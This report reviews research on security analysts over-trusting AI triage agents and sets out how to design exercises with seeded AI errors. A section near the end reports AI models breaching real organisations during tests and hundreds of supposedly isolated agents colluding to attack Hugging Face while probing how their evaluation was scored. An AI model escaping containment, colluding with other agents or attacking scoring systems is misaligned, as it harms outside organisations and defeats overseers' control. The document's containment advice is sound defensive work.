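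Skipping the review may be reasonable when analysts are scarce. Under Bono's proposal, even with an agent that is only 80% accurate, they would find about five times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. The 31 hours might be better spent on other alerts, but that depends on how much damage a missed phishing email would do.

The number of attacks analysts catch by reviewing dismissals also depends on how many were dismissed, and the example uses a high figure. At the base rate of about 12% in Microsoft's sample, an 80% accurate agent would leave about 27 malicious emails among 1,000 dismissals. Analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about 15 of them. If the agent never dismissed a malicious email, reviewing dismissals would find nothing. The agent's perfect record in the sample does not establish that it never does, because only 11 of the emails were malicious. An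 agent that misses one in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

The figures for unaided analysts are probably optimistic. One email in five was malicious in the trial, compared with one in 20 in this example, and analysts may look less carefully when attacks are rarer. A SOC could check this by giving analysts a sample of dismissed emails with the verdicts hidden. For training against over-trust, the difference between 41 attacks and 27 matters most. A successful exercise would help analysts catch more of those 14 attacks without bringing back all the false alarms that the verdicts prevented.

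### Decisions on live tickets

In the trial, analysts judged emails from an organisation they did not work for. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied analysts in their own university SOC. Six experienced analysts could ask an agent to investigate a real alert and draft the report that closes the ticket. They could choose whether to use it, and they remained responsible for the decision. The researchers compared the agent's draft with the final report on 108 tickets from April to July 2026.

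The analysts' final verdicts followed a similar pattern to Bono's results:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | What the analysts did |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | Kept all 38 verdicts |
| Uncertain | 40 | Closed 26 as harmless, left 12 uncertain and called 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | Kept 22 verdicts and lowered 8, including 7 to harmless |

No analyst overturned any of the agent's 38 harmless verdicts. Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so the agent may well have been right every time. But nobody independently re-investigated the tickets, so we can't tell from the study whether the analysts trusted the agent too much or were right to agree with it. (The counts for the harmless and malicious verdicts are worked out from several tables in the paper.)

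When analysts overruled the agent, they often had a good reason. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as harmless came from the same rule, which looks for a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students commonly run such services on the university's network. The agent had no record of this and left the alerts marked as uncertain.

In one case, the agent was clearly wrong. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their IP address. Some malware uses the same site, and the alert rule's reference notes linked to an example. The agent wrote its report as though that malware were on the computer, but the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Most of the other outright disagreements were matters of judgement, such as how seriously to take suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked.

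Banstola and colleagues see these corrections as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. They also describe an analyst who asked where a suspicious web domain in the draft had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. But the corrections they describe in detail mostly concern false or doubtful escalations, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the same analysts would notice a false dismissal. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, although they could also check the evidence without messaging the agent.

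The analysts' attitude changed when they could see where the evidence came from. At first the agent reported its findings only as text, and the analysts hardly used it. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Use of the agent rose from 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other changes also contributed, including a new report layout and instructions that analysts wrote themselves.

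A screenshot lets the analyst check that a lookup took place and what it returned without relying on the agent's account, but it does not show whether the agent looked in the right place or drew the right conclusion. In the case of the accountant's 3 a.m. login, a genuine screenshot of an empty search could make a false dismissal more convincing.

### Early mistakes and lasting habits

Analysts who use an agent every day also form an opinion of it. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) studied how such opinions develop over a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC. An AI tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a brief explanation. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or misleading. The researchers logged decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, and asked participants to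 explain their reasoning as they worked.

Two patterns were common among participants. Some relied on the tool more and more, at the risk of over-trusting it. They decided faster, disagreed with it less often and began to call their decisions "obvious". Others saw a misleading recommendation early and stayed sceptical, at the risk of under-trusting the tool. They kept checking by hand and often overruled it even when it was right. Either habit tended to last once formed, although a serious failure could still change it.

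The idea is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The methods section gives no sample size, the results include no statistical tests, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. The design is also contradictory. Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the tool behaving in the same way, so everyone would have met the same errors. Yet they compare people who met an early error with people who did not.

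The sceptics may have noticed the early mistake because they were more careful from the start. If so, the mistake would not have caused their later behaviour.

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested the effect of early experience more rigorously, though not with security tasks, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers measured whether participants followed its advice in the fifth.

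Early experience mattered only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Jones and colleagues regard the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback. Participants started with high trust, which fell only when they learned that the assistant had been wrong.

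The questions were difficult, and students in a preliminary test answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants could seldom recognise bad advice by themselves. An analyst with relevant expertise might do better. The experiments also covered only five conversations, which may be too few for reliance to grow as Malamas and Koutras describe.

If the result carries over to security work, analysts will learn more from an agent's false escalations than from its false dismissals. When they investigate a false escalation, they usually find out that the alert was harmless, but they usually don't find out that a dismissal they accepted was wrong. They could therefore become sceptical of the agent's escalations while continuing to trust its dismissals, which most need checking.

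### Confident wording and explanations

How an agent presents a verdict may also affect whether analysts accept it. Malamas and Koutras found that participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than cautious ones, and some mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions. A run of confident recommendations also led people to accept the agent's advice more quickly. Participants who already distrusted the agent took cautious wording as confirmation that they were right.

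The paper reports that this happened even when alert quality stayed the same, but it does not explain how the researchers varied the wording separately from the alerts. If the tool used confident language mainly for clearer cases, participants had good reason to accept those recommendations more often.

A written reason could help analysts find a mistake, or it could make the mistake more persuasive. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. She works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

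- A confidence display showed how likely the AI considered its answer to be right, using bars and colours.
- A written rationale gave the AI's observation, reasoning and conclusion in two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual described what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would have a lower priority if the address were not on a threat list. Some had sliders for trying other values.
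- A hybrid showed a confidence bar and let the participant open a written rationale.

| Measure | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Reported mental workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
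| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactual and hybrid explanations led to more correct decisions than the other two styles, and did not differ significantly from each other. Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most effort. Written rationales were quickest, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, though she gives no figures for how often. Many triage agents, including Microsoft's phishing agent, give written rationales.

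The experiment does not show whether any of these explanations reduces over-trust. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong. Participants could have improved their scores by catching more of its mistakes or by agreeing with it more often when it was right. Every participant received an explanation, so even the best style might be no better than a verdict alone. The trust questionnaire measured how much participants trusted the AI, not how well their trust matched its accuracy.

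The sample was also small, with 96 decisions per style, so the difference between 65% and 82% amounts to about 16 decisions. Rajhans treats the results as preliminary.

The analysts in Bono's trial saw both a wrong verdict and a plausible but false reason for it, so their 46% miss rate may come from either one. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group that saw the wrong verdict without the reason.

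### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models in SOCs for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three specialists who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: invented information (hallucination), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

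Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews and ranked above hallucination. The practitioners mainly feared missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Previous research on SOCs had focused more on the burden of false alarms.

These ratings measure concern, not how often analysts over-trust AI. The researchers chose the five risks in advance, so over-reliance was on the list before any practitioner mentioned it. Many of the practitioners' fears were about future systems they had not yet used. A few described their actual behaviour, admitting that they don't always verify a model's output. These admissions may understate the problem because people have reasons to hide careless work.

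The practitioners mostly blamed people, rather than technology, for over-reliance on AI. Their explanations included inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, persuasive wording and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether inexperienced analysts trust AI too readily. Practitioners expected junior analysts to trust it more than senior analysts would, and Rajhans noticed novices accepting its output uncritically. But the least experienced analysts in Bono's trial found more malicious emails than the others did, and he did not compare how often junior and senior analysts accepted the agent's mistakes.

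The evidence that effort matters is better, though it comes from outside security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Overturning an AI's dismissal of an alert also often takes extra work, because the analyst has to open an investigation instead of closing the ticket.

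Most of the practitioners wanted language models to err on the side of escalation, leaving a person to make the final check. Bono's results partly support this preference, since seeing the verdict harmed analysts' judgement far more on false dismissals than on false escalations. But analysts in his trial accepted 54% of the false escalations, so the human check would let through many of the extra alerts, which would take up time later.

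One SOC manager described analysts gradually skipping more reviews because the model had been reliable, until it was effectively making the decisions. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) raises a similar concern about over-reliance and loss of skill, and recommends training analysts on the automated systems they use. Neither source measures this shift. The analysts in Bono's trial worked for under an hour on average. In the university SOC, one analyst eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," but the researchers did not test whether that analyst had begun to check its verdicts less carefully.

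## Making the simulated attack and the activity around it

To practise catching an AI's wrong dismissals, trainees need a queue that mixes alerts from an attack with harmless alerts that resemble them, and logs they can use to tell the two apart. Designers can produce the attack by writing its log records, replaying a recording of an earlier attack, running a script of known attack steps on a cyber range, or letting an adversary agent attack the range live. The method determines what trainees can find when they search and how sure designers can be of the right answers.

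### Four ways to produce the attack

| Method | What goes in | What the trainee can search | How designers keep the ground truth | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic log records | A storyline, and a program or language model that writes matching log entries | Only the records that somebody thought to write | The generator labels each record as it writes it | Records are missing or contradict each other, and entries follow a recognisable template |
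| Replay of a recorded attack | Logs from a real or staged attack, with the dates shifted | Everything the original systems recorded | Designers label the recording once and reuse the labels | Trainees pass on the answers, and the attack cannot react |
| Scripted emulation | A list of known attack steps and a working range | Logs that the range's own systems write | The script records when each step ran | A step fails without notice, and every run looks alike |
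| Live adversary agent | A goal, a set of tools and limits on where the agent may go | Logs from the range, including traces of failed attempts | A recorder outside the agent captures its actions, and people match them with alerts | Some actions go unlabelled, trainees face different attacks, and the agent may leave the range |

Written records take little effort to produce, and they can portray attacks that the organisation has never suffered. The training system EduSOC uses synthetic evidence. But a written attack contains only the traces its writer thought of. Suppose whoever writes the accountant's case includes the failed logins and the successful one, but forgets the inbox rule the intruder set up. A careful trainee looks for new inbox rules, finds none and counts that in favour of the travel explanation. This would be reasonable on a real network, but in the exercise it leads to the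 wrong answer, and a trainee who loses marks for it may learn to distrust good searches.

SimSpace, which sells cyber ranges, recommends generated data for rare attacks in *Training an AI Agent Inside Realistic SOC Mission Rehearsals* and advertises that data as "noise-free". The advice is for training AI agents, but people being trained to judge verdicts learn mostly from the noise, because an attack with no harmless activity around it takes little judgement to find.

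Recorded logs are more consistent because real systems wrote them during the same events. ALERT-BENCH replayed recorded logs, and SAIBERSOC, a method for testing SOCs, injects attacks into the activity that a SOC is monitoring. If designers paste a recorded attack into logs from a different network, the victim's account may have no history before the day of the attack, and her computer may appear nowhere else. Trainees can then find the attack by looking for the newest accounts and computers, which won't help them at work. A recording also can't respond to what trainees do, so the intruder's later steps still appear in the logs even if a trainee escalates the alert and locks the victim's account.

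A script on a working range avoids both problems. The range's own systems log each step, and locking the account stops the next one. Designers still have to check that every step succeeded, because a step may fail silently after a software update, and the ground truth would then list a step that left no evidence. Scripts also tend to run their steps in the same order and at the same pace, so trainees who repeat the exercise may recognise the script rather than the attack.

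An adversary agent varies more because it chooses each step based on the result of the last one and can try another route when a defender blocks it. This makes labelling harder. The agent may make dozens of failed attempts, any of which may raise an alert. If the ground truth lists only the successful steps, a trainee who rightly escalates an alert from a failed attempt gets no credit. The agent's own account of its attack is a poor source of labels because it can leave out details. Designers need a separate recording of the agent's commands and network traffic, and someone has to match that recording with the alerts.

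For triage practice, designers can combine the methods by letting an agent attack the range several times before the course, labeling and checking the recordings, and replaying the best ones to trainees. A recording can't react to what trainees do, but triage seldom requires that because the analyst is judging evidence that already exists. A live opponent matters more when the exercise continues into incident response, where trainees' actions should change what the intruder can do.

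Designers need to label each alert "attack" or "harmless" and record which evidence settles it, because whether a trainee trusted the AI too much depends on what the available evidence shows. They also need to run the search that finds this evidence before any trainee does. If they can't find it, they should drop the alert or accept "uncertain" as a correct answer.

### Harmless activity that resembles an attack

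If every 3 a.m. login in an exercise belongs to an attack, trainees will learn to escalate 3 a.m. logins. The queue should also include alerts caused by an employee who is abroad, someone who has forgotten a new password, and a phone that keeps trying an old one. Each should have a history in the logs, so that trainees can clear the alert on evidence that the activity is harmless. These harmless cases also make the AI's mistakes believable, because a wrong explanation such as "She is on a business trip" is tempting only if the same explanation is often true of other alerts.

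A single feature can also reveal which alerts belong to the attack, as two rule names did for nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH. Designers can check for this by trying to separate attack alerts from harmless ones using only the rule name, the time of day or the source address. If that works, they need to add harmless alerts that share the revealing feature.

Trainees also need local context, such as the university analysts' knowledge of what students ran on their network. Trainees don't have this knowledge of an invented company, so designers have to give them a staff directory, a travel calendar, a list of computers and their owners, and time to read them. SimSpace recommends loading past alerts and case notes into a range so that an AI agent can learn which false alarms are common there. The same material would help human trainees.

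An organisation's own logs would make the most realistic background, but they contain employees' private information. They may also contain a real attack that nobody has noticed, and a trainee who correctly reported it would be marked wrong.

### An experiment on the rate of false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how the mix of real and false alarms affects the people who sort them. Its 52 volunteers came from computing mailing lists, an IT security office and two security courses at an American university, so many were probably students. Each played a junior analyst and sorted simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins.

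The harmless alarms resembled real attacks but had innocent explanations. Some users had connected through a virtual private network, which can make a person appear to be elsewhere. Others had used a mobile device or a cloud server, or had made a journey that was only just possible. Participants saw a small table of facts about each alarm, could consult a guide to typical travel times, and chose whether to escalate the alarm. They were not given an AI verdict, logs to search or feedback.

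The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two queues of 50 alarms. In one queue, 25 alarms were real and 25 false. In the other, 7 were real and 43 false, a false-alarm rate of 86%. (Two further alarms checked that people were reading, and one participant failed that check, leaving 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.)

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
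|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish the queue (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The differences in correct escalations and in time were statistically significant. The difference in real alarms escalated was not, but the test was weak because people in the second group had only seven real alarms, so missing one lowered a person's score by 14 points. Average detection was worse with more false alarms (69% against 78%), but median detection was not.

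Most of the drop from 80% to 33% occurred because the second group had more harmless alarms to get wrong. The reported averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its harmless alarms and the second about 23%. If the second group had judged each alarm exactly as well as the first, only about 31% of its escalations would have been correct. Designers therefore can't compare trainees on this measure if the trainees worked through queues with different base rates.

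The extra time is harder to dismiss. Participants averaged 21.4 seconds per alarm in the second group and 15.6 in the first. The paper suggests that people who saw few real alarms never formed a clear idea of what one looked like, so they had to think more about each case. Harmless alarms may also take longer to judge, and the analysis did not separate these two explanations.

Two earlier experiments summarised in the paper are more relevant to training. In 2012, Dutt and colleagues trained people on simulated alarms, of which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more attacks caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In 2018, Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, an effect that appeared when only 1% were malicious. Together, the experiments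 suggest that training with a high share of attacks helps people recognise them but leaves people unprepared for how rare attacks are at work.

### Raising attacks from 1% to 20% of alerts

This example shows what designers gain and lose by adding attacks. Suppose a triage agent dismisses one in 10 attack alerts and escalates one in 20 harmless ones. These rates are the same in both columns, and only the base rate of attacks changes.

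| In 10,000 alerts | 1% attacks | 20% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 100 | 2,000 |
| False dismissals | 10 | 200 |
| Alerts per false dismissal | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that a dismissed alert is an attack | About 1 in 940 | 1 in 39 |
| Chance that an escalated alert is an attack | 15% | 82% |

At five minutes per alert, a trainee would work for about 83 hours to see one false dismissal at the 1% rate, and just over four hours at the 20% rate. Few organisations would pay for the longer course, so some enrichment is almost unavoidable.

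The last two rows show how the 20% course misleads trainees. They see that four in five of the agent's escalations are right, and they find an attack in one of every 39 dismissals. If they expect the same in a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, they will trust escalations too much and spend too long rechecking dismissals.

In general, the chance that a dismissed alert belongs to an attack is *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)), where *b* is the base rate, *m* is the share of attack alerts that the agent dismisses, and *f* is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. A trainer can enter the SOC's own figures and show trainees both answers.

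The base rate also changes how much weight a single clue deserves. Suppose a clue, such as a login from a hosting company's address, is four times as common in attacks as in harmless activity. In a queue with 20% attacks, an alert with that clue has a 50% chance of being an attack. In a queue with 1% attacks, the chance is only about 4%. An analyst may still escalate the alert, because a missed attack does more harm than an unnecessary investigation, but an exercise with 20% attacks would have made the clue look much stronger than it is.

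Designers can reduce the problem by teaching the two lessons separately. Trainees could first work through an enriched queue with feedback to learn what false dismissals look like. They could then do a longer session near the SOC's real base rate, knowing that the rate has changed. At a 1% base rate, a session of 100 alerts would contain about one attack alert and usually no false dismissals, unless the designers seeded one. Trainees would spend much of the session leaving correct verdicts alone, which analysts also have to learn. None of the experiments above tested this sequence, so the case for it rests on their separate results.

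### Realistic equipment and realistic decisions

An exercise can have realistic equipment without realistic decisions, or the reverse. The equipment is realistic when trainees use the same SIEM as at work, on a network like their own with the same kinds of machines. The decisions are realistic when trainees have the same evidence, doubts, options and time pressure as they would at work.

Locked Shields, a yearly exercise for defenders run by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, uses very realistic equipment. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026), an article on the Estonian technology site am.ee, says the systems they protected included mobile networks, power plants and air defence. It adds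 that organisers expected about 8,000 attacks on 16 teams in two days, or roughly 500 per team. Defenders facing that many attacks get excellent practice at keeping systems running, but they seldom have reason to think that a suspicious event is innocent.

The false-alarm experiment, by contrast, used only a simple web page, but participants had to answer a question that analysts face every day, whether an odd login came from an intruder or a travelling colleague.

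To practise judging AI verdicts, trainees mainly need a realistic decision, with a plausible verdict, an innocent explanation that could be true and evidence that can settle the matter. The equipment needs to be realistic only where it affects that evidence, so the log search needs to behave like the one at work, including the ways it can return nothing. A 2015 study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, also summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, gives some support for this. It found that general security expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowing the particular network made more difference to the accuracy of their decisions. Spending on a detailed staff directory may therefore improve this skill more than spending on more machines.

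A design can also oversimplify the decision. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) recruited 80 software and IT workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to defend a diagram of six linked cloud weaknesses against a learning AI attacker. In each of 40 rounds, the participant chose one point to protect while the attacker chose one to target. The attacker succeeded if the two choices differed. Half the participants saw only the payoffs and the result of each round. The others also saw forecasts of how the attack might move through the diagram.

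The forecasts made no reliable difference. Participants protected an average of 85.9% of the data value with forecasts and 85.3% without them. This score was a weak measure of skill, because the attacker could take only one of six points per round. By a rough calculation, two players choosing at random would also leave about 86% protected. Participants also chose which version of the game to accept, so the groups may have differed from the start.

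Participants were more likely to choose a point again after defending it successfully than after failing. With forecasts, they chose it again in 36% of cases after a success and 13% after a failure. Without forecasts, the figures were 27% and 8%. Analysts judging AI verdicts might similarly return to whichever check last caught a mistake, but the game can't show this because it had no alerts or logs, and the AI recommended nothing that a participant could wrongly accept. Aref and colleagues do not claim that the game represents a working SOC.

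The game's attacker learned as it played, making about two-thirds of its choices at random in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. An average over the whole session therefore mixes an easy opponent with a harder one. A trainer who used an adversary agent that learns would also struggle to tell whether a trainee had improved or the attacker had changed.

### AI attackers in current exercises

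Large exercises have begun to use AI agents, though not yet in the form this training needs. The most prominent is Crossed Swords, from the Estonian centre that runs Locked Shields. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes it as training for people who test defences by attacking them, and for specialists in forensics and in monitoring a conflict as it unfolds. It also prepares the attacking team for Locked Shields.

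*AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Crossed Swords ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a new part of the exercise in which participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents, then worked alongside them with an emphasis on human oversight. OpenAI supplied the models. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) calls the exercise offensive training.

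Crossed Swords 2026 therefore mainly trained attackers, and the new part taught people to run agents. Neither account describes analysts judging an AI's triage of alerts. Overseeing an attacking agent may build some of the scepticism that task needs, but an operator sees what the agent is trying to do, while a SOC analyst has to work out an attacker's aims from logs.

*Exercise Crossed Swords*, by Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 edition, lists both offensive and defensive skills among the exercise's aims. DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026), from the US military's media service, reports that participants in the 2025 edition used AI-driven tools. *Crossed Swords 2025*, by Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, describes a team that watched the attackers and told them what traces they had left. Those traces, together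 with the attackers' own account of what they did, are close to what a designer needs for labelled triage practice.

Exercises for defenders have been more cautious about using AI. Cyber Coalition 2026 brought together about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner states for a week. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that human specialists played the attackers, and quotes a lead planner, Alan Sewell, as saying, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise." The planners had security and ethical concerns. Each country adapted the storylines to its own infrastructure and defended a digital version of itself. Sword 26, a US Army exercise in May 2026, also used human attackers for its cyber range session, as DVIDS's *Sword 26* (2026) describes.

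Locked Shields may have come closest. The article on am.ee says AI tools helped attackers find weaknesses and defenders notice unusual activity. It doesn't say whether those tools gave verdicts on alerts, or whether anyone checked how defenders responded when the tools were wrong.

Commercial exercises use AI in other ways. In IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack*, a human team uses AI to prepare an attack on the client, and the weaknesses the team finds become the basis for a crisis exercise with business and technology leaders. The participants practise coordination and communication, which don't require searching logs.

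### Keeping an adversary agent inside the range

Synthetic records and replays contain no working attack, so nothing can escape from them. But scripts and adversary agents carry out real steps, and an agent can choose steps nobody planned. In 2026, AI models under test reached real organisations more than once.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The cases dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These tests of AI involved no trainees, but a training exercise with a live adversary agent would also depend on a barrier between the exercise and outside systems.

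In July, OpenAI agents taking part in another security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

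That finding matters for training because an exercise also has a scoring system, a record of the ground truth and a list of seeded errors. If the adversary agent can reach any of these, it may attack them instead of the simulated company. Trainees would then be investigating an attack on the exercise itself, for which the designers have no labels.

An exercise with a live agent needs at least these safeguards:

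- The range blocks all outside connections by default. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a controlled gateway allows that one connection and nothing else.
- Staff test the barrier from inside the range before the agent starts, and again after every change to the network.
- The simulated company uses invented names, addresses and accounts. No real password or key is present, so a mistake by the agent can't open a real system.
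- The scoring system, ground truth and recordings sit on a separate network that the agent cannot reach.
- Software outside the agent enforces limits on its targets, actions and running time. Written instructions to the agent are not enough.
- A named person watches its activity, can stop it at once, and knows whom to contact if it reaches an outside system.

Trainees in a sealed range can't look up an address or web domain on an outside service, as analysts often do and as the agent at the university SOC did with VirusTotal. Designers can load saved lookup results into the range, but they have to include results for plenty of harmless addresses too. Otherwise, trainees could work out which alerts matter just by checking which addresses have saved results.

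## Putting the defensive AI and its mistakes into the exercise

To practise judging an AI, trainees need a triage agent's verdict on every alert in the queue, and some of those verdicts have to be wrong. Suppose an exercise has 60 alerts, 12 of which belong to an attack on the accountant's company. The agent's verdicts divide them as follows:

| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
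| Agent escalates | 8 | 4 (false escalations) | 12 |
| Agent dismisses | 4 (false dismissals) | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The agent is right about 52 of the 60 alerts, or 87%, but it misses a third of the attack alerts. A trainee who accepted every verdict would also be right 87% of the time, so the percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of judgement. Trainees have two hours, enough to spend five minutes on each of 15 alerts and one minute on each of the other 45, so they have to choose what to check.

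The attacker tries common passwords on many accounts and gets into the accountant's mailbox. He then sets up an inbox rule that hides incoming replies, and sends phishing emails to her colleagues. These steps raise five alerts for repeated failed logins, one for the successful login, one for the inbox rule, three for the phishing emails, and two for logins to colleagues' accounts with stolen passwords.

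### A live agent or recorded verdicts

A live agent investigates each alert during the exercise. It behaves as the product does in real use, so trainees can ask it questions, give it missing context and see it revise its conclusion. But different trainees may face different mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran security scanners based on language models three times on the same add-ons for AI agents. Overall scores mostly stayed steady, but two scanners changed their verdicts on 57% and 64% of the add-ons in one set.

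Those scanners do not triage alerts, and the verdicts in Canale's simpler triage test did not change on a second run. But when Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 300 alerts with two different models, the two versions gave different verdicts on two alerts, even though they made the same number of mistakes of each kind. If one trainee's agent misses the inbox rule and another's misses a phishing email, the trainer can't fairly compare the two trainees.

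A live agent may also correct a seeded error. If a trainee asks it who created the inbox rule, it may check, find the attacker's address and change its verdict, much as the agent at the university SOC did when an analyst told it to read the traffic. The trainee was right to ask, but no longer has a wrong verdict to overrule.

Recorded verdicts give every trainee the same mistakes, which designers can check in advance. Trainees can't ask the agent follow-up questions, but this may matter less than it seems, since analysts at the university SOC seldom asked any. The recording needs to include the agent's search history as well as its verdict. ALERT-BENCH is a useful example because it stored every search with its terms and results, and separated searches that failed from those that ran but found nothing. The log search should stay live so that trainees can run searches the agent did not.

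Recording an agent many times is affordable. Eilertsen and colleagues ran their agent 100 times with each model to study how it varied. For each model they accessed online, the 100 runs cost less than $10. Designers could do the same before a course to learn which mistakes recur. Recorded verdicts with a live log search suit most triage practice, and a live agent fits better in a later session on the SOC's own product.

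### Natural or seeded errors

Natural errors are mistakes the agent makes on its own. They are realistic, but a good agent may not make enough of them for training. On one set of 100 alerts, Jajodia and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks and misjudged four of the 50 harmless alerts. Trainees working with those verdicts would see four false escalations and no false dismissals.

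When designers seed errors, they choose where each mistake appears and know what evidence contradicts it. But they may write mistakes that no real agent would make, and trainees may learn to recognise the designers' habits.

Designers can avoid much of this by collecting natural errors from several agents and placing them where the exercise needs them. In ALERT-BENCH, the five common approaches all caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts, all missed 26, and disagreed about the other 167. Each of those 167 alerts comes with at least one false dismissal, including the agent's reasons and search history. At least one other approach escalated the same alert, which suggests that the evidence was available. Designers would still have to confirm this, because an agent can escalate an alert for a bad reason.

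### How many errors, of which kind and in what order

Four errors of each kind is a compromise. Bono needed only one false dismissal per analyst to compare groups of more than 50 people, but a trainer would learn little about one person from a single false dismissal, because that person might have guessed. If the agent makes too many mistakes, trainees will rightly stop relying on it.

The exercise needs both kinds. If every mistake were a false dismissal, trainees could do well by escalating anything that looked odd. The four false escalations here come from an employee abroad, a phone that keeps trying an old password, the IT department's own network scan and a finance program that sends bulk email. The four false dismissals each fail in a different way:

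| Alert | Agent's reason for dismissing it | Evidence against the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins on the personnel manager's account | She changed her password yesterday and probably mistyped it | The same address failed to log in to many other accounts |
| 3 a.m. login to the accountant's account | She is on a business trip | The booking in the agent's own results is for next week |
| New inbox rule in the accountant's mailbox | She often makes rules to file her email | The rule came from the attacker's address |
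| Email with a link from the accountant to a colleague | The link leads to a reputable file-sharing site | The shared file sends readers to a fake login page |

Jones and colleagues found that early mistakes can change how people treat later advice, at least when people learn the right answers as they go. Designers could therefore start with about ten correct verdicts and space the errors unevenly after that. Two versions of the queue, with the errors in different places, would help the trainer tell whether trainees missed an error because it was hard or because of where it appeared.

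One alert can also reveal the answer to another from the same attack. Once trainees know that the attacker used the accountant's mailbox to reach her colleagues, they no longer have to work out what the inbox rule means. The alert about the rule therefore has to come before the alerts about the colleagues' accounts, which is also the order of events in the attack.

### Telling trainees how accurate the agent is

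*First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. If designers tell trainees how accurate the agent is, they all start from the same figure. Otherwise, each trainee has to estimate it from a few dozen verdicts.

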